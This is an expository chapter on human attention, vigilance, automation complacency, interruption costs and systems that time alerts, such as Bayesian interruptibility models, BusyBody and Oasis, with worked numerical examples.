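P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V.

S is how much the display stands out, EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it, EX is how often the person expects something to change there, and V is how much the information matters. The small letters are weights. In practice, analysts score each display on a simple scale, then divide its total by the sum of all the displays' totals to get its share of attention. The table does this for an operator with a main panel in front and a side screen that shows the state of a backup pump. The scores are invented, and all weights equal 1.

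| | Main panel | Side screen |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 1 | 1 |
| Effort (subtracted) | 0 | 2 |
| Expectancy | 3 | 1 |
| Value | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 |
| Share of attention | 67% | 33% |

Salience and effort affect where people look, but not where they should look. Expectancy and value alone total 5 for the main panel and 4 for the side screen, so the side screen should get 44% of the operator's attention, but it gets 33%. Moving it next to the main panel would remove the effort and raise its share to 45%. A flashing light that raised its salience to 3 would have the same effect, but would be useful only if it flashed when the pump needed attention.

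SEEV has fitted eye movements very well. In simulator experiments that Wickens and his colleagues published in 2003, a version using only expectancy and value accounted for 94% of the variance in where pilots looked, and for 90% in a second experiment run as a check. Horrey, Wickens and Consalus reported about 95% for drivers in 2006. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because they describe average shares of attention across a few broad areas, such as the road ahead and a display in the car, and the analysts chose the scores. The terms also overlap, since Eisma and colleagues point out that a fast-moving dial is both more salient and more likely to change, and that people may assume it is more important too. Their own experiment supports the effort term more directly. The slope relating looks to bandwidth was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel, but 0.44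 in the arrangement that demanded the most eye movement.

Dividing the length of a typical look at a display by the share of attention the display receives gives the average time from one look to the next. A driver who gives a display 5% of the time in one-second glances looks at it every 20 seconds on average. Individual gaps can be much longer, and the model does not predict when they will occur.

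### Long watches

All these models work best for people with plenty to look at. Senders and colleagues confined their theory to an operator at full load. They considered the underloaded operator harder to analyse and, for many practical purposes, less important. But the supervisor of a reliable machine is often underloaded, and hours may pass before anything needs a response.

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a blank clock face with a pointer that jumped one step every second, with a hundred steps to the circle. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher, who sat alone for two hours, had to press a key. In each half hour, 12 of the 1,800 jumps were double, a base rate of about 0.7%. In Mackworth's 1948 results, watchers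 missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth's watchers missed a quarter of the signals. Under the alerting rule, they would count as looking all the time, so no alert could have any value. For someone on a long watch, a designer has to include in the rule the chance that the person will look at a signal and not notice it.

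In many later experiments, false alarms fell along with detections, which suggests that part of the decrement came from watchers becoming less willing to report a signal as they learned how rare signals were. Mackworth could also restore performance for a time by telephoning during the watch to ask the person to do even better, which probably would not have worked if their eyes had simply worn out.

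Automation also gives supervisors a reason to stop looking. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 people use a simple flight simulation in which they steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that detected and corrected engine faults. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the automation missed. The automation caught a constant share of faults for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and alternated between these two rates every ten minutes for the others. People with the variable automation caught 82% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant automation caught only 33%. The researchers used the term "complacency" for this failure to check.

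By a rough calculation, if the 33% applies to the better of the two constant systems, that system and its supervisor together missed about 8% of all faults. The variable system caught fewer faults on its own, 72% on average, but together with its supervisor it missed only about 5%. This is a poor reason to build unreliable machines, but it means that a better machine reduces missed faults by less than its own error rate suggests.

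"Complacency" may be an unfair word for what happened. Neville Moray, who studied how operators sample instruments, objected that missing a fault does not prove that someone looked too seldom. Under Senders's or Carbonell's model, an operator should look less often at something that seldom goes wrong, and will sometimes miss a fault as a result. To show complacency, an experimenter needs a model of how often people should look and evidence that they looked less than that. The fault goes unnoticed either way, but the remedy changes, because telling people to be more careful will not help much if they are already dividing their attention sensibly. In the same experiments, people caught nearly every fault when watching the gauges was their only task. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not remove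 it.

### The work that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that this problem comes from how designers divide the work. They regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator then has to do the tasks the designers don't know how to automate, watch the automation, and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. The operator is unlikely to notice this after the alarm has worked well for years. Making operators write down the readings at intervals does not help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

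Taking over is also difficult for an operator whose skills and grasp of the process have decayed. Bainbridge noted that in some plants operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An alert can bring someone to the panel in seconds, but it can't give them that feel for the process. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. An alert about the size of the compensation would be more useful than one about the final failure, because the operator would still have time to learn what is happening.

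Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because it does so better or faster than a person, it makes little sense to ask that person to check them as they happen. AI agents raise the same difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable when the agent is nearly always right, but they also let unusual errors through.

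### Exhaustion or underload

Psychologists disagree about why detection falls during a long watch. According to the resource theory, the watcher has to keep making the same fine judgement without a break, which uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it recovers. In support, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in a 2008 review that people rate such tasks as demanding and stressful. Detection also falls more when events come quickly, when signals are faint and when the watcher has to compare each event with a standard held in memory.

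According to the underload theory, the task is too dull to hold attention, so people drift into doing it mechanically and think about something else. Mackworth's telephone call supports this, as does the finding that people report more wandering thoughts as a watch goes on. In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in which capacity stays the same but people gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it goes to daydreaming. This fits both sets of findings fairly well, which also makes it harder to refute.

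Under both theories, a design should not rely on a supervisor watching unaided for more than about half an hour, and both would support rotating supervisors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The theories differ on what to do during the watch. If watching exhausts people, the machine should make signals easy to notice, show the normal value next to the current one so that nobody has to remember it, and keep unnecessary alerts to a minimum, since each one requires another judgement. If underload is the problem, a supervisor needs something to do, and an occasional alert that requires a real decision could help beyond the information it carries.

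Adding activity to remedy underload can easily backfire, because in the 1993 experiment the other tasks drew people away from the automation. The extra activity should therefore involve the machine that needs watching. In a later experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned the monitoring task to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and people caught more of the automation's failures after it resumed. A developer supervising a coding agent could easily try this by writing or debugging part of the same program by hand from time to time. This would take some of the time the agent was meant to save, but probably less than the developer would need to rebuild an understanding of the program after a serious failure.

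## What an interruption costs and how a machine can estimate it

The email example used an invented table for the cost of an interruption. To replace it with real numbers, a designer has to measure what people lose when a machine interrupts them. The machine then has to infer from indirect evidence which state the person is in.

### Getting back to a task

After an interruption, people need a moment to collect their thoughts. Psychologists call this delay the resumption lag and measure it from the end of the interruption to the first action on the original task. Altmann and Trafton, in *Task Interruption*, measured a lag of 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted actions. Boehm-Davis and Trafton found that even interruptions of a quarter of a second slow people down.

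An extra two seconds hardly matters in itself, but it suggests that the person has lost something and has to recover it. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue that the person has partly forgotten a goal, meaning an intention to do something, such as "correct the total in row 12". They treat goals like any other memory, so goals fade and compete with each other, and the most active one at a given moment directs what the person does. Earlier theories assumed that people keep goals in a stack, where finishing the newest goal uncovers the one below it and nothing gets lost.

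In their model, the activation *m* of a goal is

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*),

where *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal from memory and *T* is the goal's age. One retrieval takes about a tenth of a second, and *T* uses the same unit. Someone who concentrates on a goal for 1.5 seconds retrieves it 15 times, which gives it an activation of ln(15/√15), or about 1.35. If a chime then takes the person's attention away, the retrievals stop but *T* keeps growing. The activation falls to 0.58 when the goal is seven seconds old and reaches zero at about 22 seconds. Below zero, the person cannot normally retrieve the goal without help.

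Rehearsing every goal for longer keeps each one active for longer, but the old goals then interfere more with new ones. Suppose a new goal arises every seven seconds, as Altmann and Trafton estimate for people solving a puzzle. With 1.5 seconds of rehearsal per goal, the newest goal's activation peaks about 0.65 above that of the most active old goal. With three seconds per goal, the gap is only 0.30. They conclude that one to two seconds is about right, so people can't protect themselves from interruptions just by concentrating harder on everything.

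A cue, such as a half-typed number in row 12, can help a person recover a faded goal, but only if the person noticed it while the goal was still active and it is still there afterwards. The moments just before an interruption therefore matter. A ringing telephone gives someone a few seconds to notice where they are before the conversation starts, a period Altmann and Trafton call the interruption lag.

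Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and have to remember a series of intermediate goals. Nobody interrupted the players, so the model's account of interruptions was still a prediction. Altmann and Trafton acknowledged that the evidence on interruptions available in 2002 was sparse and often contradictory.

### What makes an interruption cheap or expensive

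Later experiments have supported much of the prediction. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, interrupted people who were solving a similar puzzle, the Tower of London. People resumed faster if they could prepare before the interruption, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed while they were away. This fits the proposal by Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, that people use the interruption lag to prepare their return.

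The person has to notice the warning, however. In another set of experiments by Hodgetts and Jones, a short tone two seconds before the interruption reduced the resumption lag, but a blinking dot helped little. Playing the tone four seconds ahead worked no better. Two seconds may therefore be enough for someone to note their place in a simple puzzle, though a writer halfway through an argument might need longer.

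Longer interruptions are usually more disruptive, since the suspended goal has more time to fade from memory. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found this for interruptions of up to a minute. They also found that demanding interruptions were more disruptive than easy ones and that length and difficulty interacted, probably because an easy interruption leaves people free to keep rehearsing what they were doing. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) likewise found that people took longer to recover a goal after a longer or more complex interruption.

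Experiments disagree about how much an interruption's length matters. In *What Makes Interruptions Disruptive?* (1989), Gillie and Broadbent found that length mattered little, while the interruption's complexity and its similarity to the main task mattered more. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the experimenters measured. People can make up for an interruption by working faster later, so the total time they take on a task may not show a slowdown that is clear in the first few seconds after they return to it.

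The effect of similarity between an interruption and the task is harder to predict. Under the memory-for-goals account, an interruption about the same subject could cue the suspended goal and make the task easier to resume. An interruption that uses the same kind of material could also leave memories that compete with that goal, as when someone adding a column of figures has to read out a telephone number. A developer whose agent asks about the program they are both working on could experience either effect, so a designer should not assume that a related question causes little disruption.

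An interruption is also more disruptive when the person has a lot in mind. Iqbal and Bailey found that people interrupted during periods of high mental workload took longer to resume and were more annoyed. A program should therefore expect an alert to be more disruptive when it has evidence that the person is partway through a mental calculation than when it detects only that they are typing.

### Errors after a few seconds

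In 1987, an airline crew taxiing for takeoff was interrupted repeatedly, had its runway changed, and never set the wing flaps. The circuit that should have warned them also failed, and the aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff. Measuring resumption lag would miss this kind of error, because the crew skipped the step rather than hesitating over it.

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, designed a task to produce such errors in the laboratory. They showed each of 300 students a letter and a digit on a screen and asked a series of questions about them in the order given by the word UNRAVEL. At U, students said whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics. At N, they said whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it, and at R, whether the colored character was red or yellow. After L they started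 again at U. Everyone could spell the word, so a student who did the wrong step had lost their place rather than failed to learn the sequence.

About every six steps, the screen showed a few characters that the students had to type before continuing. Two groups of 100 typed four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. Immediately afterwards, they did the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. A third group typed only two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, and did the wrong step 4.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% otherwise. The interruptions made the students lose their place but did not make them any worse at answering the question at a given step.

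The 2.8-second interruption took no longer than an ordinary step of the task, so fading memory alone cannot explain the errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that doing one step normally prepares a person for the next, and that an interruption breaks this connection by moving attention elsewhere. The kind of interruption made no difference in the longer version, where the group typing letters that were also answers in the main task lost their place as often as the group typing digits.

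After the longer interruptions, students repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one, but the reverse was true without an interruption. Repeating a step does little harm if it only checks something, but could be expensive if it makes a payment.

The students hardly slowed down. After a 4.4-second interruption they took 3.04 seconds for the next step instead of 2.73, and after the shorter one they lost no measurable time. But the longer interruptions also caused about four extra errors per hundred. If each error took ten minutes to find and repair, the errors would add an average of 24 seconds per interruption, about 80 times the delay. The harm from an interruption therefore depends heavily on the consequences of a mistake, which a machine can't estimate only from how hard someone is concentrating.

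The task probably exaggerates how often a short interruption causes an error, since nothing on the screen showed students where they had been. In most earlier experiments, people took much longer to resume but made few extra errors, perhaps because they could use a richer display to reconstruct what they had been doing. Interruptions can also help. Altmann and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Ariga and Lleras, who argued that a brief break restores attention to a monotonous task and can prevent the vigilance decrement. An occasional alert might therefore do the supervisor of a quiet control room more good than harm.

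### Interruptions at work

In laboratory studies the experimenter decides when an interruption ends, but at work, people who leave a task to answer a message may go on to do something else. To see how long they stay away, Iqbal and Horvitz logged two weeks of computer use by 27 Microsoft employees, 2,267 hours in total, for *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007). The participants, who included managers, researchers and software developers, received on average 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant-message alerts an hour.

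Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that an alert caused a switch if the person moved to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds. People did so after 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant-message alerts. They spent about nine and a half minutes on email and whatever followed from it before returning to any program they had left, and about eight minutes on instant messages and what followed. When they had responded immediately, they took a further 16 and a half minutes to settle back into the suspended work after an email, and 11 minutes after an instant message. After 27% of alerts, they took more than two hours to return to the window they had been using.

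These times can't all be losses. At the average rates, a participant would have responded immediately to about 1.7 email alerts and 2.3 instant messages an hour. Multiplying each by the combined time away and time to settle back gives almost 90 minutes of disruption per hour, so the periods must overlap. Much of that time was also presumably spent on useful work, such as answering the email. The averages are also misleading because a few very long absences raise them. For the return after an immediate response to email, the standard deviation was 27 minutes, well above the average.

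The study also had no control group. People may respond to an alert at once because they were about to stop anyway, and some of the long absences would probably have happened without an alert. Everyone interviewed afterwards said they habitually checked their email without one.

If one point stands for one minute of lost work and an error takes ten minutes to repair, the longer laboratory interruption causes a loss of about 0.4 points. The field figure is 26 points, counting the whole absence after an email alert. In the email example, an alert about the first message was worth 3.48 points, so the computer should send it if the laboratory figure is right but not if the field figure is. The true figure is almost certainly in between, and a designer could narrow it down by delaying some alerts at random and comparing how much work people finish.

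The logs are more useful for showing how people prepare for an interruption and recover from it. Participants completed 0.78 paragraphs a minute before an alert, and 12.8 a minute between an email alert and an immediate response. That period lasted only about two seconds, so the higher rate amounts to fewer than one completed paragraph for every two alerts, but it is still about 16 times the usual rate. People apparently use this period, the interruption lag, to reach a stable point, as the memory-for-goals account predicts.

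People also returned sooner to a window that was more than three-quarters visible than to one that was less than a quarter visible. This fits the idea that a visible window acts as a cue, although people might simply keep in view the windows they intend to return to. Iqbal and Horvitz suggest that software should save the whole working context when someone leaves it, and perhaps replay the last few actions when they come back. Showing supervisors what they were doing before an alert may reduce disruption as much as timing the alerts better.

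Interruptions do more than take up time. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Anderson, Hübener and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Kushlev and colleagues in which 221 people spent one week with as many phone notifications as possible and another with as few as possible. Participants reported more symptoms of inattention and hyperactivity in the week with more notifications. In a study by Pielot and Rello, people who turned off their notifications felt more productive but also worried about being slow to respond and felt less connected to others. Designers should consider both the stress that alerts cause and the stress people feel when they don't know whether they have missed something.

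### Inferring attention from evidence

Even with a correct cost for each state of attention, the machine needs the probability of each state. Horvitz and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it influences, plus a table of probabilities for each variable. In their network, appointments, the time of day and nearby deadlines influence the person's state of attention. Attention influences the sounds in the office, and attention and the program in use together influence how the person types and moves the mouse.

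The computer observes the sounds, the programs and the typing, and reasons back to the state. It does this with Bayes' theorem, which for a state *F*ⱼ and evidence *E* gives

p(*F*ⱼ | *E*) = p(*E* | *F*ⱼ) · p(*F*ⱼ) / Σₖ p(*E* | *F*ₖ) · p(*F*ₖ).

The numerator is the probability of the state before the evidence, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be in that state. Dividing by the sum of these products over all states makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

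In the email example, with the same starting probabilities, the computer now detects two minutes without typing. We assume this happens 10% of the time in focused work, 30% in light work and 90% when the person is idle.

| State of attention | Probability before | Chance of no typing | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Light work | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.375 |
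| Idle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.375 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.24 | 1.0 |

With the same costs as before, the expected cost of alerting falls from 5.75 to 3.31. That is just below the first message's value of 3.48 points, so the computer should now announce that message.

But the person may be reading. Suppose a document viewer is in front, as it is a tenth of the time in all three states. The viewer alone is then no evidence about attention, but it changes how to interpret the lack of typing, because even someone who is concentrating hard seldom types while reading. If the chance of no typing with the viewer in front is 80% in focused or light work and 90% when idle, the probabilities of focused work, light work and idleness become 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11, close to their starting values. The expected cost goes back up to 5.69, so the computer should wait. The network has typing depend on both attention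 and the application because a program that treated typing and the open application as unrelated evidence would have interrupted a reader.

Horvitz and colleagues also describe a version in which the state at one moment depends on the state a moment earlier. Someone who was almost certainly writing a report a minute ago is probably still writing it, so a short pause should change the estimate less than it did in the table. Without this dependence, the estimate could jump every time the person stopped to think.

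The same network also estimates the inspection interval, since how often people check messages depends on what they are doing. A person who is easy to interrupt may also be about to check the inbox. If an idle person would open it in two minutes, an alert about the first message would be worth only 0.23 points, less than the half point lost by interrupting them. A designer who updates the cost of an interruption but keeps a fixed inspection interval would send too many alerts to idle people.

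### Learning the estimates from people

Horvitz and colleagues first built their models by hand, but the probabilities can also be learned from data. A program records what a person does, obtains a judgement of how interruptible they were, and learns which signals go with which judgements. In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), James Fogarty, Scott Hudson and colleagues tested whether this could work with cheap sensors in an ordinary office.

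Researchers recorded four office workers for about 600 hours and asked them at random moments to rate their interruptibility on a scale from 1 to 5. They then noted from the recordings what simple sensors could have detected, such as whether someone was talking, typing or using the telephone. Models trained on these simulated sensors predicted whether the person had given the least interruptible rating. For comparison, strangers watched short clips of the recordings and made the same judgement.

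The strangers were right about 77% of the time, and the models did slightly better. But a program that never predicted the least interruptible category would have been right about 68% of the time, because only about a third of the ratings were in it. A colleague who knew the person might also have done better than the strangers. Still, the result suggests that a computer can match a visitor's impression from the doorway without a camera or any understanding of the work. The most useful signal was whether anyone was talking.

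The ratings limit how well any such model can perform. If people misjudge their own interruptibility one time in ten, even a perfect model would appear to be wrong 10% of the time. There is good reason to think people do misjudge it. Two of Iqbal and Horvitz's participants said that alerts seldom influenced when they switched to email or messages, but the logs showed them switching immediately on several occasions. Participants in general were largely unaware of how long they stayed away. The students in the UNRAVEL experiment would also have had little reason to report a cost, because they resumed almost without delay, even though they made errors. A model trained on self-reports predicts when people feel interruptible, which is useful for avoiding annoyance, but not necessarily when an interruption does harm.

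A rating from 1 to 5 also can't be subtracted from the value of a message. To get a cost in dollars, Horvitz and Apacible asked people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption. Their Interruption Workbench, a set of tools for recording events and training models, combined data on computer activity, sound, video and calendars. Participants reviewed recordings of their own work and labeled periods by how costly an interruption would have been. A model trained on these labels then predicted the probability of each cost level without first determining whether the person was writing or reading.

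Suppose that someone would pay 50 cents to avoid an interruption at a low-cost moment, $2 at a medium one and $6 at a high one. If the model gives these three levels probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected cost of interrupting is $3.70. The calculation has the same form as the expected cost of alerting, but the person sets the prices. Since nobody has to pay these prices, the method is better at showing that one interruption is about ten times as bad as another than at showing how many dollars either is worth.

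Labeling recordings afterwards takes time, and people may not remember how they felt. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) instead occasionally prompted people during a training period to report how interruptible they were at that moment. It used the answers to build a personal model that could then estimate the cost of interrupting them, without further prompts, from their recent computer activity, meetings, location, the time of day and whether a conversation was going on.

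The questions used to train the model are themselves interruptions. If each question does as much harm as an average alert in the email example, 5.75 points, then 20 questions do 115 points of harm. Perfect knowledge of the person's state would save at most 0.44 points per message, so it would take about 260 messages to make up for the training, and more with an imperfect model. A question that takes one click is probably less disruptive than an alert about email, but a program should still ask only as often as it needs to. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, applied the logic of the alerting rule by having the program ask when the expected improvement in the model was worth the disruption. But the program needs examples of people who are too busy to answer, so the most useful questions often come at the worst times.

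### Wearables, new users and privacy

Signals from the body might reveal concentration that typing does not. In *Sensing Interruptibility in the Office*, Züger, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested this with 13 professional software developers over two weeks. Computer activity alone predicted the developers' interruptibility with about 75% accuracy, and data on heart activity, sleep and movement alone with about 68%. Using both was only about one percentage point more accurate than using computer activity alone. For a supervisor at a desk, a wristband therefore seems to add little to data on computer activity. It could be more useful for someone who walks around a factory.

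*ProMemAssist* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses smart glasses to estimate what the wearer has in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The system models how new information displaces and interferes with old, much as goals interfere in the memory-for-goals account, and weighs the value of offering help against the cost of interrupting. In a test with 12 people, it offered help more selectively than a system that relied on a language model alone, and people engaged more with its help. This is encouraging, but such a small test of a prototype can't show that the estimate of working memory is correct. The system could have done better simply because it interrupted less.

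A model also has to work for people who were not in its training data. The four workers in Fogarty's first study had similar jobs and their own offices, where talk is a good sign of being busy. In an open-plan office, the microphone would mostly pick up other people, and a programmer may be least interruptible when silent. The approach became more credible when a later study by the same group used real sensors with a wider range of office workers and its models still matched human judges. But people also differ in how much an interruption disrupts them. In the UNRAVEL experiment, some students never lost their place, while others did so on as many as 18% of steps. Similarly, when Gmail predicted which mail was important, personal models made fewer errors than a single model for everyone. A sensible design would start with a general model and adjust it as the person accepts or dismisses alerts,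 although a dismissed alert may mean that the message was unimportant, not that the moment was bad.

These estimates require the computer to watch the person closely. Iqbal and Horvitz collected less by shortening window titles and recording only a few keys, such as periods, carriage returns and shortcuts for saving and pasting. The Notification Platform used facial pose and conversation as evidence, which many people would find more intrusive. Since simpler signals do nearly as well in an office, a designer has little reason to start with a camera. The program can also make its estimate on the person's own computer, delete the recordings and send other machines only the estimated cost of interrupting.

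Even that one number can be sensitive. A record of when an employee could be interrupted with little disruption also shows when they appeared idle, and a manager could use it to judge them. Employees who suspect this have a reason to look busy, for example by keeping open a document they are not reading. The computer would then overestimate the cost of interrupting them and hold back alerts they needed.

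## Choosing the moment and form of an alert

An alert that is not worth an interruption now may be worth one in two minutes, when the person has finished a paragraph. The alerting rule compares alerting now with waiting until the person next looks unprompted, so it does not by itself find the best moment in between. A designer has to decide whether the person or the machine picks that moment, how long an alert may wait for it, and how noticeable the alert should be.

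### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) gives the example of an operator who steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents look for events that could affect its mission. With the immediate method, an agent interrupts as soon as it finds something, and the operator has to stop steering. With the negotiated method, the agent only announces that it has something, and the operator chooses when to deal with it. With the mediated method, another program works out when the agents may interrupt. The scheduled method allows interruptions only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

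McFarlane used a game adapted from Nintendo to compare the methods. Diplomats jumped from an embassy, and the player moved a pair of stretcher-bearers to bounce each one three times on the way to safety. In each round of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 matching tasks arrived, in which the player picked a shape by its color or outline. Each matching task covered the game completely while the diplomats kept falling. Thirty-six people practiced for about an hour and then played for another hour, using every method and also doing each task alone.

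The immediate version showed each matching task on arrival. The negotiated version flashed a blank matching task for 0.15 seconds, after which players could switch to the waiting tasks and back whenever they liked. The mediated version counted the diplomats on the screen and held matching tasks back while the count was high, unless too many tasks had piled up. The scheduled version switched to the matching tasks every 25 seconds.

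| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Accuracy on matching tasks | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Matching tasks completed | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Promptness on matching tasks | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Speed on a matching task once shown | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
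| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

Where a cell names two methods, the experiment found no significant difference between them. McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general choice, but that the immediate method is better when small delays matter. Both conclusions hold because players put off tasks when they can. McFarlane noticed that some players waited until the game went quiet and then cleared the whole queue, while others seemed to keep track of the hidden game in their heads and did single matching tasks in its gaps.

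### Whether the person or the machine should choose

These results make a good case for leaving the choice to the person, who knows better than any sensor what they are doing. People also seem able to tell which method suits them, since the method a player liked best tended to be the one with which that player saved the most diplomats and pressed the fewest wrong keys. Seventeen players ranked negotiation first, but five ranked it last. Players' ratings of their own skill at handling interruptions, given before the game, predicted almost nothing about how they did, so a settings page that asks new users how they want to be interrupted will probably get poor answers. It would be better to ask after they have tried the alternatives.

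Supporters of letting the machine choose can reply that McFarlane's mediator was very crude. It counted diplomats but ignored whether one was about to hit the ground. A better mediator might have timed interruptions better than the players did, and even this one got more matching tasks done than negotiation did. Negotiation also takes attention, because each announcement is a small interruption and the person then has to remember that something is waiting. People also don't always know how much an interruption disrupts them, as Iqbal and Horvitz's logs showed.

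A mediator creates work, though, because somebody has to check that it isn't holding back the wrong alerts. For a long time, there was also little evidence that clever mediators worked. Iqbal and Bailey complained in *Oasis* (2010) that nobody had yet shown that systems such as Priorities and the Notification Platform choose moments when interruptions do less harm.

A person can also state in advance how long each kind of message may wait, and the machine can look for the best moment within that limit.

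### Bounded deferral

Under bounded deferral, a machine holds an alert while the person is busy and delivers it as soon as they become free, or at a fixed limit if they don't. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied how long such waits would be. They used a program that let people define "busy" with rules about their computer activity and nearby conversation. Over three working days, it recorded 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and the great majority ended within one to two minutes.

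They describe the length of a busy spell as an upper limit on how long a message would have to wait. This is true of any single spell, but the average wait is longer than the average spell, because long spells catch more messages. If messages arrive at random, the average wait is

(*mean*² + *standard deviation*²) / (2 × *mean*),

which comes to about 53 seconds. That is still under a minute, so the case for waiting survives the correction.

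To estimate how many interruptions a limit would prevent, the researchers compared the arrival times of a week of email for two of these people with their busy spells. If the computer had announced every message at once, the first person would have received 20 alerts while busy and the second 80. With a four-minute limit, those counts would have fallen to 4 and 0. For the second person, a limit of just over a minute would have kept every message the classifier rated as highly urgent out of the busy spells.

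These figures are calculated from logs, so they show how many alerts would have moved but not whether anyone would have worked better. They also depend heavily on the definition of "busy". A busy spell may appear to end after 43 seconds only because someone stopped typing to think. In recordings from the Interruption Workbench, periods of high interruption cost lasted 21 seconds on average for a program manager and 202 seconds for a software developer, so a time limit that suits the manager would seldom help the developer.

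*Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* treats the choice of limit as a problem in decision theory. The numbers from the email example illustrate the basic idea. Suppose a message is worth an interruption and loses 0.212 points for each minute it goes unread. Interrupting focused work has a penalty of 8 points and interrupting light work a penalty of 3, so alerting the person after they relax saves 5. Waiting another minute is worthwhile if the chance that they relax in that minute is more than 0.212/5, or about 4%. For a message that is certainly urgent, which loses 0.5 points a minute, the threshold is 10%. The limit should come when the chance falls below the message's threshold. The chance probably does fall over time, since a spell of focused work that has already lasted ten minutes is more likely to be a meeting or a deadline than a short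 burst of typing.

The researchers then added bounded deferral to Priorities. Users set sliders to limit how long alerts in each class of urgency could be delayed, and the program predicted how many alerts per hour each setting would produce. This let users control the policy without having to decide about each message.

### Waiting for a breakpoint

Bounded deferral requires a way to recognize a good moment to interrupt. A pause in typing is a weak sign of one. A better sign is the boundary between two steps of a task, which psychologists call a breakpoint. In perception research, people who watch a video of somebody folding clothes or washing dishes largely agree, to within about a second, on where these boundaries fall. Mental effort drops briefly at a breakpoint, which probably explains why interruptions do less harm there. Iqbal and Bailey cite an experiment in which interruptions in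 the middle of a task made people take up to 27% longer and make up to twice as many errors.

Observers can reliably recognize breakpoints of three sizes in computer work. A programmer reaches a fine breakpoint when switching from editing code to compiling it, a medium one when moving from one source file to another, and a coarse one when leaving the program for a music player. In Iqbal and Bailey's earlier experiments, people recovered more easily after interruptions at coarser breakpoints. But coarse breakpoints are rarer, so waiting for one takes longer.

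Their system, Oasis, detects breakpoints without any description of the task. It records events such as mouse movements, window switches and finished lines of code. Every few seconds, a statistical model uses the last 30 seconds of events to classify the moment as a coarse, medium or fine breakpoint, or as no breakpoint. Observers marked the breakpoints in recordings of people working, and a learning program then trained the models by finding which events tended to come just before them.

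An application sending an alert through Oasis specifies what size of breakpoint to wait for and the longest acceptable delay. It can also request the coarsest breakpoint within that time. When a smaller one comes first, Oasis uses past data to decide whether to wait. For example, if the person reaches a medium breakpoint with 50 seconds left, Oasis checks how often a coarse breakpoint followed a medium one within 50 seconds. If that was rare, it releases the alert immediately.

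Detection was much harder outside the training data. On recordings like those it had learned from, the programming model found 71% of coarse breakpoints, 84% of medium ones and 96% of fine ones. With new users, the system and the user agreed on only 43% of breakpoints in programming and 40% in drawing diagrams, and the system often got the size wrong. Iqbal and Bailey then retrained the models to ignore size, which raised detection to 59% and 52%. This may be good enough for alerting, because a missed breakpoint only delays an alert until the next one detected. A false detection is worse, because it causes the badly timed interruption that the system should prevent.

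Sixteen students tested the retrained system for about two hours each, half of them programming and half drawing, and received 16 notifications. When notifications waited for a breakpoint, reported frustration fell by 20% and the time people took to acknowledge them fell by 25%, compared with immediate delivery. The notifications waited about 90 seconds on average, so people still got the information later than with immediate delivery. Iqbal and Bailey also measured how long people took to get back to work, but report no improvement in their summary. The evidence that waiting for breakpoints reduces frustration is therefore stronger than the evidence that a system like Oasis saves time.

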